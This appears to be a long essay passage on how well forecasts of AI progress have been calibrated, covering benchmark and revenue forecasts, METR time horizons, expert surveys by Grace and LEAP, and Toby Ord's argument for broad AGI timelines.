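The seven percentages average about 77%, close to the 80% that calibrated people would achieve. Economists in the Survey of Professional Forecasters and people in most laboratory experiments did far worse. The forecasters here also erred in both directions, since the median forecaster guessed too high on software repairs and public concern.

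This evidence is limited. On each question, fewer than two in five respondents gave a usable interval, and those who did were probably the more careful ones. Everyone also forecast the same seven outcomes, so the hundreds of intervals were tested against only seven results. On OSWorld, a later correction raised the outcome from 66.3% to 72.6%, and the share in the table may be based on the lower figure.

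A crowd's median can be accurate even when many individual ranges are too narrow. On FrontierMath, the median forecast was within one point of the outcome, but almost a quarter of the individual intervals missed it. Some were too high and others too low, so the errors canceled out. The median also rose a great deal while the survey was open, after OpenAI announced in December 2024 that its o3 model had raised the best reported score from 2% to about 25%. The median was about 30% below the eventual outcome among people who answered before the announcement, and about 10% above it among those who answered afterwards.

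The revenue forecasts were too low mostly because the starting figure was outdated and growth was faster than expected. The survey told entrants that revenue was $4.7 billion, which relied on an August 2024 number for OpenAI. By the end of that year, revenue was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the supplied figure, and the same multiple of $6.4 billion would have been about $22 billion. The outdated baseline therefore accounts for roughly half of the shortfall, measured as a ratio. The rest arose because revenue grew about 4.8-fold in one year, while many of the forecasters who explained their reasoning had assumed it would double or triple. Forecasters can widen their ranges to allow for uncertain growth, but they are unlikely to allow for an error in a number they were given as fact.

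The Cybench forecasts went wrong for other reasons. Some forecasters judged the tasks to be hard and didn't extend the trend in scores. Others expected AI companies not to publish high scores, since these might suggest that a model was dangerous.

Respondents to the survey also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its official rating of the risk from its models in three areas. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. These forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, about the same as answering 50% each time. Three questions are weak evidence, but the forecasters' knowledge of AI didn't help them much here.

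AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* introduced a new edition of the survey, with questions on benchmark scores, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up work. Its forecasts run to the end of 2026, so nobody can grade the full set before January 2027.

### Ranges that could not all be right

The readers who answered Carlini's questionnaire in late 2024 did much worse. For one question, they gave 90% intervals for the share of human entrants in a major programming contest that the best AI system would beat by 2027. The intervals were so narrow and scattered that no possible percentage fell inside more than half of them, so Carlini could show two years before the outcome that his readers were overprecise.

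Scattered answers also mean that many of the ranges were in the wrong place. Some readers put the top of their range below 50%, although Carlini thought a model available when they answered would already have beaten half the entrants in some contests. A few months later, OpenAI's o3 ranked in the top 1% of people on the contest site Codeforces. Carlini also thought that anyone whose range for the price of using a model left out one dollar per million tokens (the small chunks of text that models process) was probably already wrong. DeepSeek was charging about that in early 2025.

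Not everyone's range was too narrow. One reader gave a range from $2 billion to $20 trillion for the value of the leading AI companies, while a few others were 90% sure it would be between $300 billion and $500 billion. Carlini said he might begin settling clear cases in 2026, but the first full grading can't happen until 2027.

The two surveys probably drew on similar people, so the large difference in their results is odd. Carlini's questions required a range, which may have brought in people who had no intuition for what a 90% interval is, whereas AI Digest made the range optional. AI Digest also asked about one year ahead and gave respondents current figures.

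### Forecasts that events overtook in 2026

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, has asked a standing group of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public for forecasts since 2025. One question was about the "time horizon" measured by the evaluation group METR. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, in hours of a human expert's work, at which a model is expected to succeed at a given rate. METR times people on software tasks, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve that shows how its success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The 80% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 80%.

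In a survey that opened on April 20, 2026, LEAP asked how long the 80% horizon would be at the end of the year. The highest figure at that point was 1.5 hours, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The median forecast was 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

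The experts' median implied a doubling about every seven months, which was close to the long-run trend. As with revenue, part of the error came from the starting figure. METR can take weeks or longer to test a model and doesn't test them all, so the published record lags behind the models that already exist. Anyone who extended the trend from 1.5 hours started from an out-of-date figure.

Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, had a similar experience with the 50% time horizon. In January 2026, when the best model's horizon was about five hours, her median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. Within two months a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had an estimated horizon of 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) judged her forecast much too conservative.

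It may be impossible to tell whether the true value fell within her range. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the uncertainty about one existing model was larger than her whole range for the end of the year. METR has warned since May that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the rate of doubling changed by less than 10% under every variation of the analysis, but that a systematic error in the human completion times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add, in the full title of METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

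A forecaster who will be graded on METR's number needs a wider range to allow for this kind of measurement error, even though the extra width doesn't reflect uncertainty about the pace of AI. Suppose Cotra's range described only her uncertainty about the models, and the measurement adds an independent error as large as the one for Opus 4.6. On a logarithmic scale, the two standard deviations are about 0.58 and 0.64, which combine to √(0.58² + 0.64²) = 0.87. Her 20th and 80th percentiles should then be about 12 and 50 hours instead of 15 and 40.

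In January, Cotra picked five tasks that she thought AI had an 80% chance each of managing by the end of 2026, and five harder ones to which she gave 20% each. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), which she wrote, reports that by August AI had clearly managed two of the easier tasks, beating a Pokémon game and solving the hardest problem at that year's mathematics olympiad, and probably a third. Among the harder tasks, it had arguably produced mathematics worthy of a top journal, but it was nowhere near organizing a wedding. If her probabilities were right, AI should manage about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones by the end of the year. The count in August was consistent with that. But she thought that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% sooner than she had predicted, so probabilities for a fixed deadline can turn out well even when the forecaster has the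 pace wrong.

The panel's largest surprise was in mathematics. Between August and September 2025, LEAP asked 277 experts for the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports medians of 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers. OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about a year after the survey, before the median expert's 80% interval began.

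Many of the experts with low forecasts pointed out that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in the 25 years since the prize began. If solutions arrive at random at that rate, the chance of another is about 9% by the end of 2027, 19% by the end of 2030 and 46% by the end of 2040. The median expert's first two answers almost exactly match the first two of these figures, as if AI would make no difference before the 2030s. Others relied on the rule that at least two years must pass after publication before anyone can receive the prize, but that rule affects when the institute pays, not when AI solves the problem.

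A quarter of the experts gave at least a 50% chance by 2030, and another quarter gave 10% or less. Those in the first group often cited a January 2025 statement by the head of Google DeepMind that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, which later turned out to be Navier–Stokes. The skeptics either didn't mention it or dismissed it as corporate talk. DeepMind didn't publish the solution, but those who took the statement as evidence that such a problem could soon be solved were closer to the truth.

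### How much wider ranges would have helped

Suppose each forecast of a date follows a normal distribution on a suitable scale, such as the logarithm of the waiting time. Doubling the width of these forecasts without moving their medians would have raised the probability of the events that surprised people, but not enough to make them seem likely.

| Event and forecaster | Stated chance by the deadline | With double the width | With triple the width |
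|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by 2025, superforecasters | 2.3% | 16% | 25% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025, experts | 8.6% | 25% | 32% |
| Millennium Prize problem by 2027, experts | 10% | 26% | 33% |

A forecaster whose median date is later than the deadline gives the event less than a 50% chance of happening in time, however wide the range. On the olympiad question, doubling the width would have improved the superforecasters' Brier score from 0.95 to 0.71, and answering 50% would have scored 0.25.

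Moving the median halfway to the true date, with the width unchanged, gives the same probabilities as doubling the width, but it gets a better log score on the date itself. Doubling the width halves the height of the whole distribution, which subtracts ln 2, or 0.69 nats, from the score, and moving the median avoids that loss. As the earlier calculation for biased forecasts showed, widening recovers only part of what a better median would.

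Widening a forecast also lowers its score when the outcome is close to the median. For a normal forecast, doubling the width improves the log score only when the outcome is more than 1.36 standard deviations from the median, which is just outside the 80% interval. On each question in the AI Digest survey, most people who gave intervals would have scored worse by doubling them, even on revenue, where 58% of the intervals contained the outcome. The minority who missed by a lot would have gained much more than the others lost. The case for wider ranges is very strong for Carlini's readers.

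Forecasters who move their median need to know which way to move it, and the record only partly shows this. Since 2021, forecasts of what AI can do in mathematics have repeatedly been too low, and so were the forecasts of revenue for 2025. Forecasts of research output and public concern were too high, as were the software scores that the AI Digest entrants expected and the overall pace in *AI 2027*. A forecaster who had learned from MATH and MMLU to expect faster progress everywhere would have done better on the olympiad and the Millennium Prize problems, but worse on the questions where forecasts were too high. When forecasters can't tell which kind of question they face, a wider range is the honest response, and in AI that range needs to extend to earlier dates as well as later ones.

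## What does the breadth of AI expert surveys measure?

Some of the widest published ranges for human-level AI come from surveys, the best known of which are led by Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers of 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues. In October 2023 these researchers collectively gave a 10% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the data and found that the combined chance reaches 80% only in 2110. The 80% interval, which spans the 10% to 90% chances, therefore runs from 2027 to some time after 2110. When the question was about every occupation instead of every task, the combined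 chance reached 10% in 2037 and 80% in 2843.

The survey's curve mixes the researchers' own uncertainty with their disagreement and the effects of how Grace and colleagues worded the questions, so an interval of several centuries isn't necessarily a sign of humility.

### From three answers to a curve

Half the respondents, chosen at random, said how many years it would take for a milestone to become 10%, 50% and 90% likely. The other half gave the chance of reaching it within three fixed periods, such as 10, 20 and 50 years. Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution, a right-skewed curve with two adjustable parameters, to each person's three answers, then averaged the fitted probabilities for each year. If one researcher's curve has reached 90% by 2050 and another's has reached 10%, the average for 2050 is 50%.

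A curve with two parameters usually can't pass through three points. Adamczewski gives the example of a respondent who answered 90% for the chance within 150 years, where the fitted curve implied 99.98%. The fit removed nearly all the probability that the respondent had left for beyond 150 years. But most of the fits were acceptable, and more flexible curves hardly changed the average.

The late end of the range for occupations also relies on extrapolation. Respondents who answered about fixed periods gave median chances of automating every occupation of 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20 and 10% within 50. A gamma curve fitted to these three numbers reaches 50% in about 2181 and 90% in about 2389, yet this half of the sample answered no question about years after 2073. Grace and colleagues also entered "never" as 100 million years, and such answers lower the average probability in every later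 century.

The shaded band around the average curve in the published chart shows only how precisely the sample measures average opinion. The band was thinner in 2023 than in 2022 because more people answered, not because their forecasts had converged. According to Adamczewski, a band wide enough to hold 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the whole chart.

### Two confident people, one wide curve

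Suppose Ingrid is sure that a milestone will arrive between 2030 and 2034, and thinks each of those five years is equally likely. Tomás is just as sure that it will arrive between 2070 and 2074.

| Forecast | 80% interval | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Ingrid | Mid-2030 to mid-2034 | 4 years |
| Tomás | Mid-2070 to mid-2074 | 4 years |
| Average of their probabilities | End of 2030 to end of 2073 | 43 years |
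| Average of their dates | Mid-2050 to mid-2054 | 4 years |

The third row uses the surveys' method. Its interval consists mostly of the years from 2035 to 2069, which Ingrid and Tomás both rule out. Averaging their dates at each percentile instead gives a short interval, but it lies entirely in years that both rule out.

The answers about occupations look somewhat like this pair. Adamczewski found that for 2080 and 2100 they form two clusters, one near 0% and the other near 100%. The answers about tasks were less polarized. He prefers the median respondent's probability for each year, which gives a more concentrated curve. With tasks and occupations combined, the curve reaches 20% in 2048 and 80% in 2103. He has very low confidence that the median is better than the mean, and he recommends publishing the spread of opinion alongside it. The middle half of respondents gave chances from 1%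 to 60% by 2048.

### How much of the width is disagreement?

In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP), Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) split the variance of the pooled forecasts into each person's own uncertainty and disagreement between people. They asked experts for their 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, fitted a distribution to each person's answers and pooled the results. Across all questions of this kind, 49% of the variance came from experts' own uncertainty and 51% from disagreement between them. Among the public, only 37% came from people's own uncertainty.

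For example, the experts forecast what share of American work hours generative AI would assist in 2030. The pooled distribution had a standard deviation of 22 percentage points, and 53% of its variance was within experts. A typical expert's own standard deviation was therefore about 22 × √0.53 = 16 points. Even when disagreement between experts accounts for half of the variance, it makes the pooled distribution less than 50% wider than a typical expert's, because standard deviation is the square root of variance. The exact split depends on the shape that Murphy and colleagues assumed for the tails, since they asked only about the middle half of each person's distribution.

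The disagreement does not come from differences between professions. Computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists differed significantly in only 7.8% of comparisons, about what chance would produce.

A similar split can be made for Grace's 2023 survey using the answers Adamczewski tabulates for people who named numbers of years. It is rough because it assumes the answers are normally distributed on a logarithmic scale and treats the median answers as those of a typical person.

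| Milestone | Median answers for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance | Middle 70% of answers for a 50% chance | Share of variance within people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task | 5, 20 and 50 years | 7 to 50 years | About 47% |
| Every occupation | 40, 70 and 100 years | 20 to 200 years | About 9% |

For occupations, the typical respondent's 80% interval was about 60 years long, from 40 to 100 years away. The middle 60% of the averaged curve, from 2051 to 2843, is thirteen times as long. Most of the extra length comes from disagreement among respondents and from the extrapolated tails. Few respondents seem to have expected so much disagreement. When Grace and colleagues asked respondents how much their views on when machines would manage every task differed from the typical AI researcher's, 44% said "not much" and 10% said "a lot".

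### Why averaging calibrated forecasts makes them too wide

Murphy and colleagues warn that averaging forecasts into a pooled distribution, as they do, may not be the most accurate way to combine them. They cite Ranjan and Gneiting's result that averaging calibrated forecasts in this way produces a miscalibrated one. The average includes disagreement between forecasts as extra uncertainty, although combining their different information should reduce the error.

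Let Y be the outcome, mᵢ each person's best guess and m̄ the average guess. For any outcome,

(Y − m̄)² = average of (Y − mᵢ)² − average of (mᵢ − m̄)²

Call the last term D, for disagreement, and let V be the average variance that people state. If everyone is calibrated, their squared errors average V in the long run, so the squared error of the average guess averages V − D. The pooled distribution has a variance of V + D, which is 2D too large. Suppose each person states a standard deviation of 10 years and D is 25. The pooled standard deviation is √125 = 11.2 years, but the average guess is typically wrong by √75 = 8.7 years, so the pooled range is about 29% too wide.

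The same equation can reveal overprecision before the outcome is known. The squared error of the average forecast can't be negative, so the respondents' squared errors must average at least D. If D is larger than V, their ranges are too narrow as a group. When members of the public forecast the share of American ride-hailing trips that driverless cars would provide in 2030, 66% of the variance was between people and 34% within them. Whatever the share turns out to be, their stated standard deviations are at most √(34/66), or 72%, of what their errors will justify. On the rough figures for occupations, the AI researchers' ranges are at most about a third as wide as they should be on a logarithmic scale. For the experts in LEAP, 49% of the variance overall was between people and 51% within them, so they could be calibrated only if their average forecasts turned out almost exactly right.

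Averaging forecasts can make up for some or all of individuals' overprecision. Suppose people's errors have a standard deviation of 10 years, they state only 5, and D is 37.5. The pooled variance is 25 + 37.5 = 62.5, and the squared error of the average guess is 100 − 37.5 = 62.5. The pooled forecast has the right width, although each person's range was half as wide as it should have been. So a well-calibrated survey average is no evidence that the respondents know how uncertain to be.

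### Answers that moved with the wording

Grace and colleagues gave random groups different versions of a question to test whether its form changed the answers. People asked to name years for fixed probabilities gave machines a 50% chance of managing every task within 17 years, while people asked to give probabilities for fixed years put the 50% point 34 years away. The event and its definition were the same, so the 17-year difference can't reflect anything about AI, but it is much smaller than the 45-year interval that a typical respondent gave.

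The gap between tasks and occupations is larger, at 69 years. The combined median was 2047 for every task and 2116 for every occupation. The 2016 and 2022 surveys also had gaps of more than sixty years. Yet an occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every occupation too.

Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Respondents asked about occupations first considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, which may have brought obstacles to mind. Some people may have thought of physical work only when they read "occupations", or may have forecast when employers would adopt the machines, although they were told to consider only feasibility. To the extent that respondents had different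 events in mind, the gap does not measure their uncertainty.

If the two questions are equivalent, though, the stated ranges were much too narrow. The typical 80% interval among people who named years was 2028 to 2073 for tasks and 2063 to 2123 for occupations. The median answer for a 50% chance was 2043 for tasks and 2093 for occupations, so each lies outside the typical interval for the other question. A researcher who had noticed that rewording the question could move the answer by fifty years would have had reason to give a wider range, but hardly anyone saw both versions.

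The averaged curve includes both the fixed-year and the fixed-probability answers, so some of its apparent disagreement comes from how the questions were worded. People who quote the survey tend to leave out the difference between tasks and occupations. Adamczewski checked twenty articles that cited it and found seven that gave at least one of the two dates. Six gave only the date for tasks, and one gave both.

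### How the milestone forecasts fared

The surveys also asked about narrower milestones, some of which have now happened. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Scott Alexander graded the 32 that 352 experts had forecast in 2016. Judged by the median dates, six had come early and six late. The experts' "90% confidence interval" had been wrong only once, because AI had still not beaten the best human players of the video game Angry Birds. This would usually be called an 80% interval, since Grace had asked for the dates at which each milestone became 10% and 90% likely. One miss in about a dozen is slightly fewer than a calibrated 80% interval would produce, though many of the unmet milestones had not yet reached the date by which they could count as late.

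Alexander was less impressed by the 2022 survey, which asked a mostly new group the same questions. Nine milestones came earlier than the median forecast and none came later. Eight of the nine fell outside the interval. Some had already happened when the experts answered. For example, an AI had beaten top poker players in 2019, but the median forecast for that milestone was 2027. Alexander considers whether such questions confused people, but the experts did no better on five milestones that ChatGPT reached about three months after the survey. They had expected these to take four to ten years.

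He suspects the experts mostly chose a delay that sounded right for the difficulty of the task. The extreme case is Platt's Law, a half-joking rule that people always put transformative AI about thirty years away. Over six years of unsurprising progress, forecasts that responded only to evidence about a fixed date would stay where they were, while forecasts that always named the same delay would move six years later. The median milestone moved three years later. In the journal version of their paper, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues likewise found that forecasts for 15 of the 18 tasks they compared with 2016 had moved later. On this account, the 2016 intervals did well partly because five to ten years happened to be about right at the time.

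Like the milestones in the 2022 survey, the mathematics milestones have since been reached earlier than forecast. The median date for AI to prove theorems worthy of a top journal was 2066 in the 2016 survey and 2037 in the 2022 survey. The 2023 respondents put it 22 years away, and put a solution to a long-standing problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, 27 years away. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution came less than three years after the 2023 survey.

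### A date for AGI, and a share mistaken for a probability

In *FAQ* (2025), Grace wrote that she had run a fourth survey in 2024 and that its results were coming soon. She advises readers to treat all these forecasts as rough estimates. In early 2026, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* still used the 2023 survey as the latest large one.

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panelists when most of them would agree that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100. Assuming they do, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance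 by 2065.

These dates look later and less certain once the condition is removed. Multiplying by 80% gives a chance of about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The overall median is around 2057, and the 80% interval extends past 2100 because a fifth of the probability is on later dates or never. These figures are approximate because they combine median answers to separate questions. The 26 years between the quartiles also can't be compared directly with the breadth of Grace's averaged curve, because LEAP usually reports the median of the experts' answers at each percentile, which leaves out most of their disagreement.

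The panel's first survey shows how easy it is to misread what a number measures. Murphy and colleagues originally reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. Following up a criticism by Yarrow Bouchard, the blogger titotal pointed out in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that the panelists had instead predicted what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose "rapid" in 2030 as the best description of progress.

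Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and expects 85% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it otherwise. The expert's average prediction for the share choosing "rapid" is 0.23 × 85% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 35%. Another expert might be certain that progress will not be rapid but expect 23% of colleagues to call it rapid anyway. That expert would answer 23%, and the original report would have presented the expert's complete certainty as substantial doubt.

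At least one superforecaster admitted misreading the question, so nobody can be sure which question respondents were answering. The institute corrected the wording to say that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose "rapid". It defended asking about the panel because researchers can score that prediction in 2030, even if people still disagree then about how fast progress was. Ezra Karger, a coauthor, also said the error didn't greatly affect the report's main findings. titotal accepted that it didn't invalidate the rest of the report, but recommended asking experts directly for their own probability and adding separate questions about the panel.

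## Should disagreement among experts make an AI timeline broad?

The combined curves from expert surveys are wide partly because the experts disagree. Toby Ord thinks readers should reflect that disagreement in their own forecasts. In *Broad Timelines*, which Forethought published in March 2026, he rejects the usual debate between short and long timelines and concludes that a broad distribution is "the correct epistemic response to the lasting expert disagreement".

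### Two routes to a broad forecast

Ord first argues that no one should settle on a narrow range of years when so many intelligent, well-informed people disagree. If two people have equally good judgment, each will see an issue more clearly than the other about half the time, so a forecaster who gives rivals almost no chance of being right is claiming to have much better judgment than they do. Many rivals also come from other fields, with evidence and rules of thumb that no single person can assess.

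The argument works even if the forecaster gives the rivals far less than equal weight. Suppose Ruth's own reasoning rules out any date after 2035, while a rival camp expects the milestone between 2040 and 2060, with a median of 2050. If she gives the rivals a 20% chance of being right, her median hardly moves, but her 90th percentile moves to 2050, because half of that 20% falls after that year. Her 90th percentile stays below the rivals' range only if she is more than 90% sure they are wrong.

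Ord's other premise is that many experts have broad distributions themselves, so even a reader who adopts one expert's view will usually end up with a wide range. He cites Epoch AI's collection of leading estimates from 2023, in which every 80% interval spanned at least 50 years.

The two premises may overlap. If an expert's late tail already allows for the chance that rivals are right, a reader who adds the rivals' forecasts counts the same disagreement twice. Whether this happens depends on what the expert publishes. The AI Futures Project publishes "all-things-considered" forecasts. One commenter on Ord's essay usually gives numbers closer to what he would think before deferring to anyone, so that people don't end up deferring to each other in a circle. He says his full view is a bit wider and has a later median, so a published range can be narrower than what the forecaster believes overall.

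### Wide forecasters in both camps

Ord's main example is Daniel Kokotajlo, a leading figure in the short-timelines camp.

| Forecaster | Milestone | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2027 | 2030 | After 2050 |
| Ord | AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals, and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress | 2029 | 2038 | About 2126 |

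Ord also divides Kokotajlo's forecast, which peaks in 2028, by American presidential terms. The forecast puts 28% of the probability in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% later than that.

Ord and Kokotajlo could both honestly say they don't know when their milestones will be reached. But Ord gives his about a one-in-five chance within five years, while Kokotajlo gives his a better than even chance. Some of that gap comes from the difference in milestones. The rest is a disagreement about how much probability to put on the next few years, and calling both forecasts "broad" hides it.

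Someone who trusted whichever forecaster gave the wider range would follow Eli Lifland on one milestone and Kokotajlo on another. In August 2026, Kokotajlo's 80% interval for Automated Coder was about three years long and Lifland's was 43. For superintelligence, however, another commenter on Ord's essay noted that Kokotajlo's interval ran for 168 years, from 2027 to 2195, and Lifland's for 137, from 2028 to 2165.

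A forecaster with short timelines can still express uncertainty. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* says its authors are "highly uncertain" and cannot predict a specific year with confidence.

### Are the experts forecasting the same event?

Some of the disagreement comes from definitions, because forecasters are predicting different events. In January 2025 Dario Amodei thought that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, gives a median date of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists six events that people may mean by a "timeline", including a new capability, an effect on the physical world, AI taking over AI research, and the point after which human decisions no longer matter.

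Suppose two people agree that AI will take over AI research in 2030 and transform the economy in 2040. If one gives only the first date and the other gives only the second, they will seem to disagree by ten years. Once they notice that they were dating different events, neither has any reason to widen their forecast.

Experts still disagree when they all answer the same question. In 2023 Kokotajlo, Erdil and Ajeya Cotra all forecast when AI could replace people in 99% of current fully remote jobs, and Ord reports that their medians were very different. The AI Futures Project's three forecasters likewise shared a definition of Automated Coder.

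Disagreements over definitions can also hide disagreements about how AI will develop. Ord gives three examples of a transformative threshold: AI that could take over, AI that has made half of people permanently unemployable, and AI that has doubled the pace of technological progress. One commenter expected the first to come years after the other two. Another replied that AI able to do the second and third would speed up conceptual work on AI algorithms more than a hundredfold. By that estimate, ten years of such work would take about five weeks, and a further month of training would produce a vastly superhuman system. The first commenter then said only that a gap of years was plausible. Whether the three thresholds would be reached at about the same time depends on how quickly AI would improve itself, which is a large part of the debate over timelines.

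Ord accepts that his definition is vague but sees no precise one that would serve as well. Forecasters answering the remote-jobs question have trouble with the last 1% of jobs, some of which may stay with humans for legal or personal reasons. They then need a second forecast to get from that date to the deadline for making AI safe, which is the date Ord cares about.

### How many independent opinions are there?

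Experts on AI timelines read each other and rely on much of the same evidence. Ord's examples of broad forecasts include an illustrative curve by Benjamin Todd and the view of the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Patel had reproduced Todd's curve and said it pretty much represented his own uncertainty, so the two are hardly separate pieces of evidence.

A formula shows why this matters. If n experts each make errors with variance σ², and any two experts' errors have a correlation of ρ, the error of their average guess has variance

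σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

The typical gap between the experts' guesses depends on σ² × (1 − ρ), because an error they all share doesn't make them disagree. Suppose there are ten experts, and each one's error has a standard deviation of 10 years.

| Correlation between errors | Standard deviation of the guesses around each other | Standard deviation of the average's error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 years | 3.2 years |
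| 0.5 | 7.1 years | 7.4 years |

When experts rely on the same evidence, their forecasts look closer together and their average is less accurate. This strengthens Ord's case for a broad timeline, because the visible disagreement understates how wrong all the experts could be. But it weakens any argument based on how many experts are on each side.

The trend in METR's time horizons is one possible source of shared error. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of that trend with data on how AI companies use their own models. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times those OpenAI found in its internal work and 41 times those Google found. Work inside a company is messier than METR's test tasks, so the lengths needn't match, but forecasters who treat the trend as a guide to real research could all predict progress far too early.

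### Should someone with better evidence defer?

Ord says that broad timelines are right "for most of us", which allows exceptions for people who know more. For example, an employee who has used an unreleased model may have good reason to give a narrower range than an outsider would. But it is hard to tell this person apart from someone who only feels better informed.

Like Ord, the AI Futures Project starts from the disagreement among experts, but it reaches a different conclusion about what to do. In *AI Futures Model* (2025), it observes that experts disagree and mostly seem not to have thought deeply about forecasting AGI, and it takes this as a reason to make its own forecast. If this is right, many of the experts are not the equals that Ord's first premise requires.

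Past accuracy could help a forecaster decide which experts to treat as equals. Todd found that superforecasters had underestimated recent AI progress the most and that AI experts did better. A forecaster would have done well to assume that what company leaders expected in six months would take six to 18 months. This is a reason to give company leaders' forecasts more weight than their commercial interests might suggest, at least on what models can do.

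That record may not carry over to other questions. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, an earlier scenario by Kokotajlo. The scenario's technical forecasts held up, including chatbots that write notes to themselves, but most of its political and cultural ones did not. Nardo expects politics and the economy to matter more from now on.

A forecaster can be an expert on one step of a forecast but not on the next. Suppose an engineer has inside evidence that justifies an 80% chance of automated AI research by the end of 2027. She knows no more than anyone else about whether this would lead to superintelligence within a year, and she thinks the experts on that question are evenly split. She doesn't need to defer to others on the first step, but her evidence there doesn't justify confidence about the second, so her chance of superintelligence by the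 end of 2028 through this route should be about 40%.

### What a broad timeline leaves undecided

Several people accepted Ord's broad distributions but disputed his conclusions. The commenter who limits his deference gave a 25% chance of full automation of AI research within two and a half years and 50% within five. He agreed with Ord's apparent thesis but thought most people should still do work that assumes short timelines. He thought such work has more effect because short timelines are riskier, fewer people are working on them, and plans can be made for a world much like today's. He also thought the work would remain useful if AI came later. Someone replied that such work may not be harmless, because AI companies use the possibility of early arrival to justify pushing ahead.

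Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) separates the probability of a scenario from its leverage, meaning how much good a given effort would do if that scenario occurred. A planner needs both, but a distribution over dates gives only the probabilities.

Ord illustrates the effect of probability with the decision to write a book, which takes about five years to have an effect. He gives transformative AI a 20% chance of arriving first, so the book keeps 80% of its expected value. If that chance were 50%, the book would keep half, and it would have to be worth twice as much as a quicker project, instead of 1.25 times as much, to be the better choice. Ord thinks people's best option is often several times better than their second best, so a long project could still be the best choice at either probability. His critic's case for short timelines therefore depends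 more on leverage than on the width of anyone's forecast.

Ord also warns against using uncertainty to justify planning only for the more convenient date. A minister who hears that experts find both 2028 and 2045 credible may feel free to plan for 2045. Ord compares this minister to a mayor who hears that the volcano next to the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't, because some experts think it won't. In a later interview, he added that a town facing an eruption within a year needs an evacuation plan, while one with ten years can build earthworks to divert the lava, so the mayor should start on both. Waiting for the experts to agree is no better, since Ord expects the uncertainty to last until the event is close.

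Mowshowitz considers a plan bad if it assumes that the crucial events will come after 2027, and also if it fails if they do.

### Allowing for what a model leaves out

Disagreement with other people is one reason to widen a forecast, and doubt about one's own model is another. The AI Futures Project's forecasters also had to decide how much to trust their model.

Brendan Halstead's model gave a 70% chance of Automated Coder by January 2030 and a nearly 90% chance by January 2035, which he lowered to 60% and 80%. His figures would follow from a 20% chance that the model is badly wrong, if the chances in that case are only 20% by 2030 and 40% by 2035. Then 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 20% = 60%, and 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80%. Halstead didn't describe his adjustment this way, and other combinations would fit, but the example shows that a modest doubt about the model is enough to produce cuts of this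 size.

The omitted factors he could name pointed in both directions. He expected more investment in computing than the model's inputs assumed, which would bring the date forward, and thought slow progress on alignment might delay it. He wrote that the factors he couldn't name should move the median later.

Allowing for omitted factors can also narrow a forecast. Halstead adjusted the model's estimate of the time from Automated Coder to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually everything. The model leaves out AI's help in designing and making hardware, so he capped this period at two, five or ten years in most simulations. In a quarter of them he also set a minimum of six months to allow for unknown bottlenecks.

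The team's previous model had put a slightly harder coding milestone in December 2028, but Lifland's own median was 2030. He also moved the new model's date later, but by less, because the team had tested that model more thoroughly.

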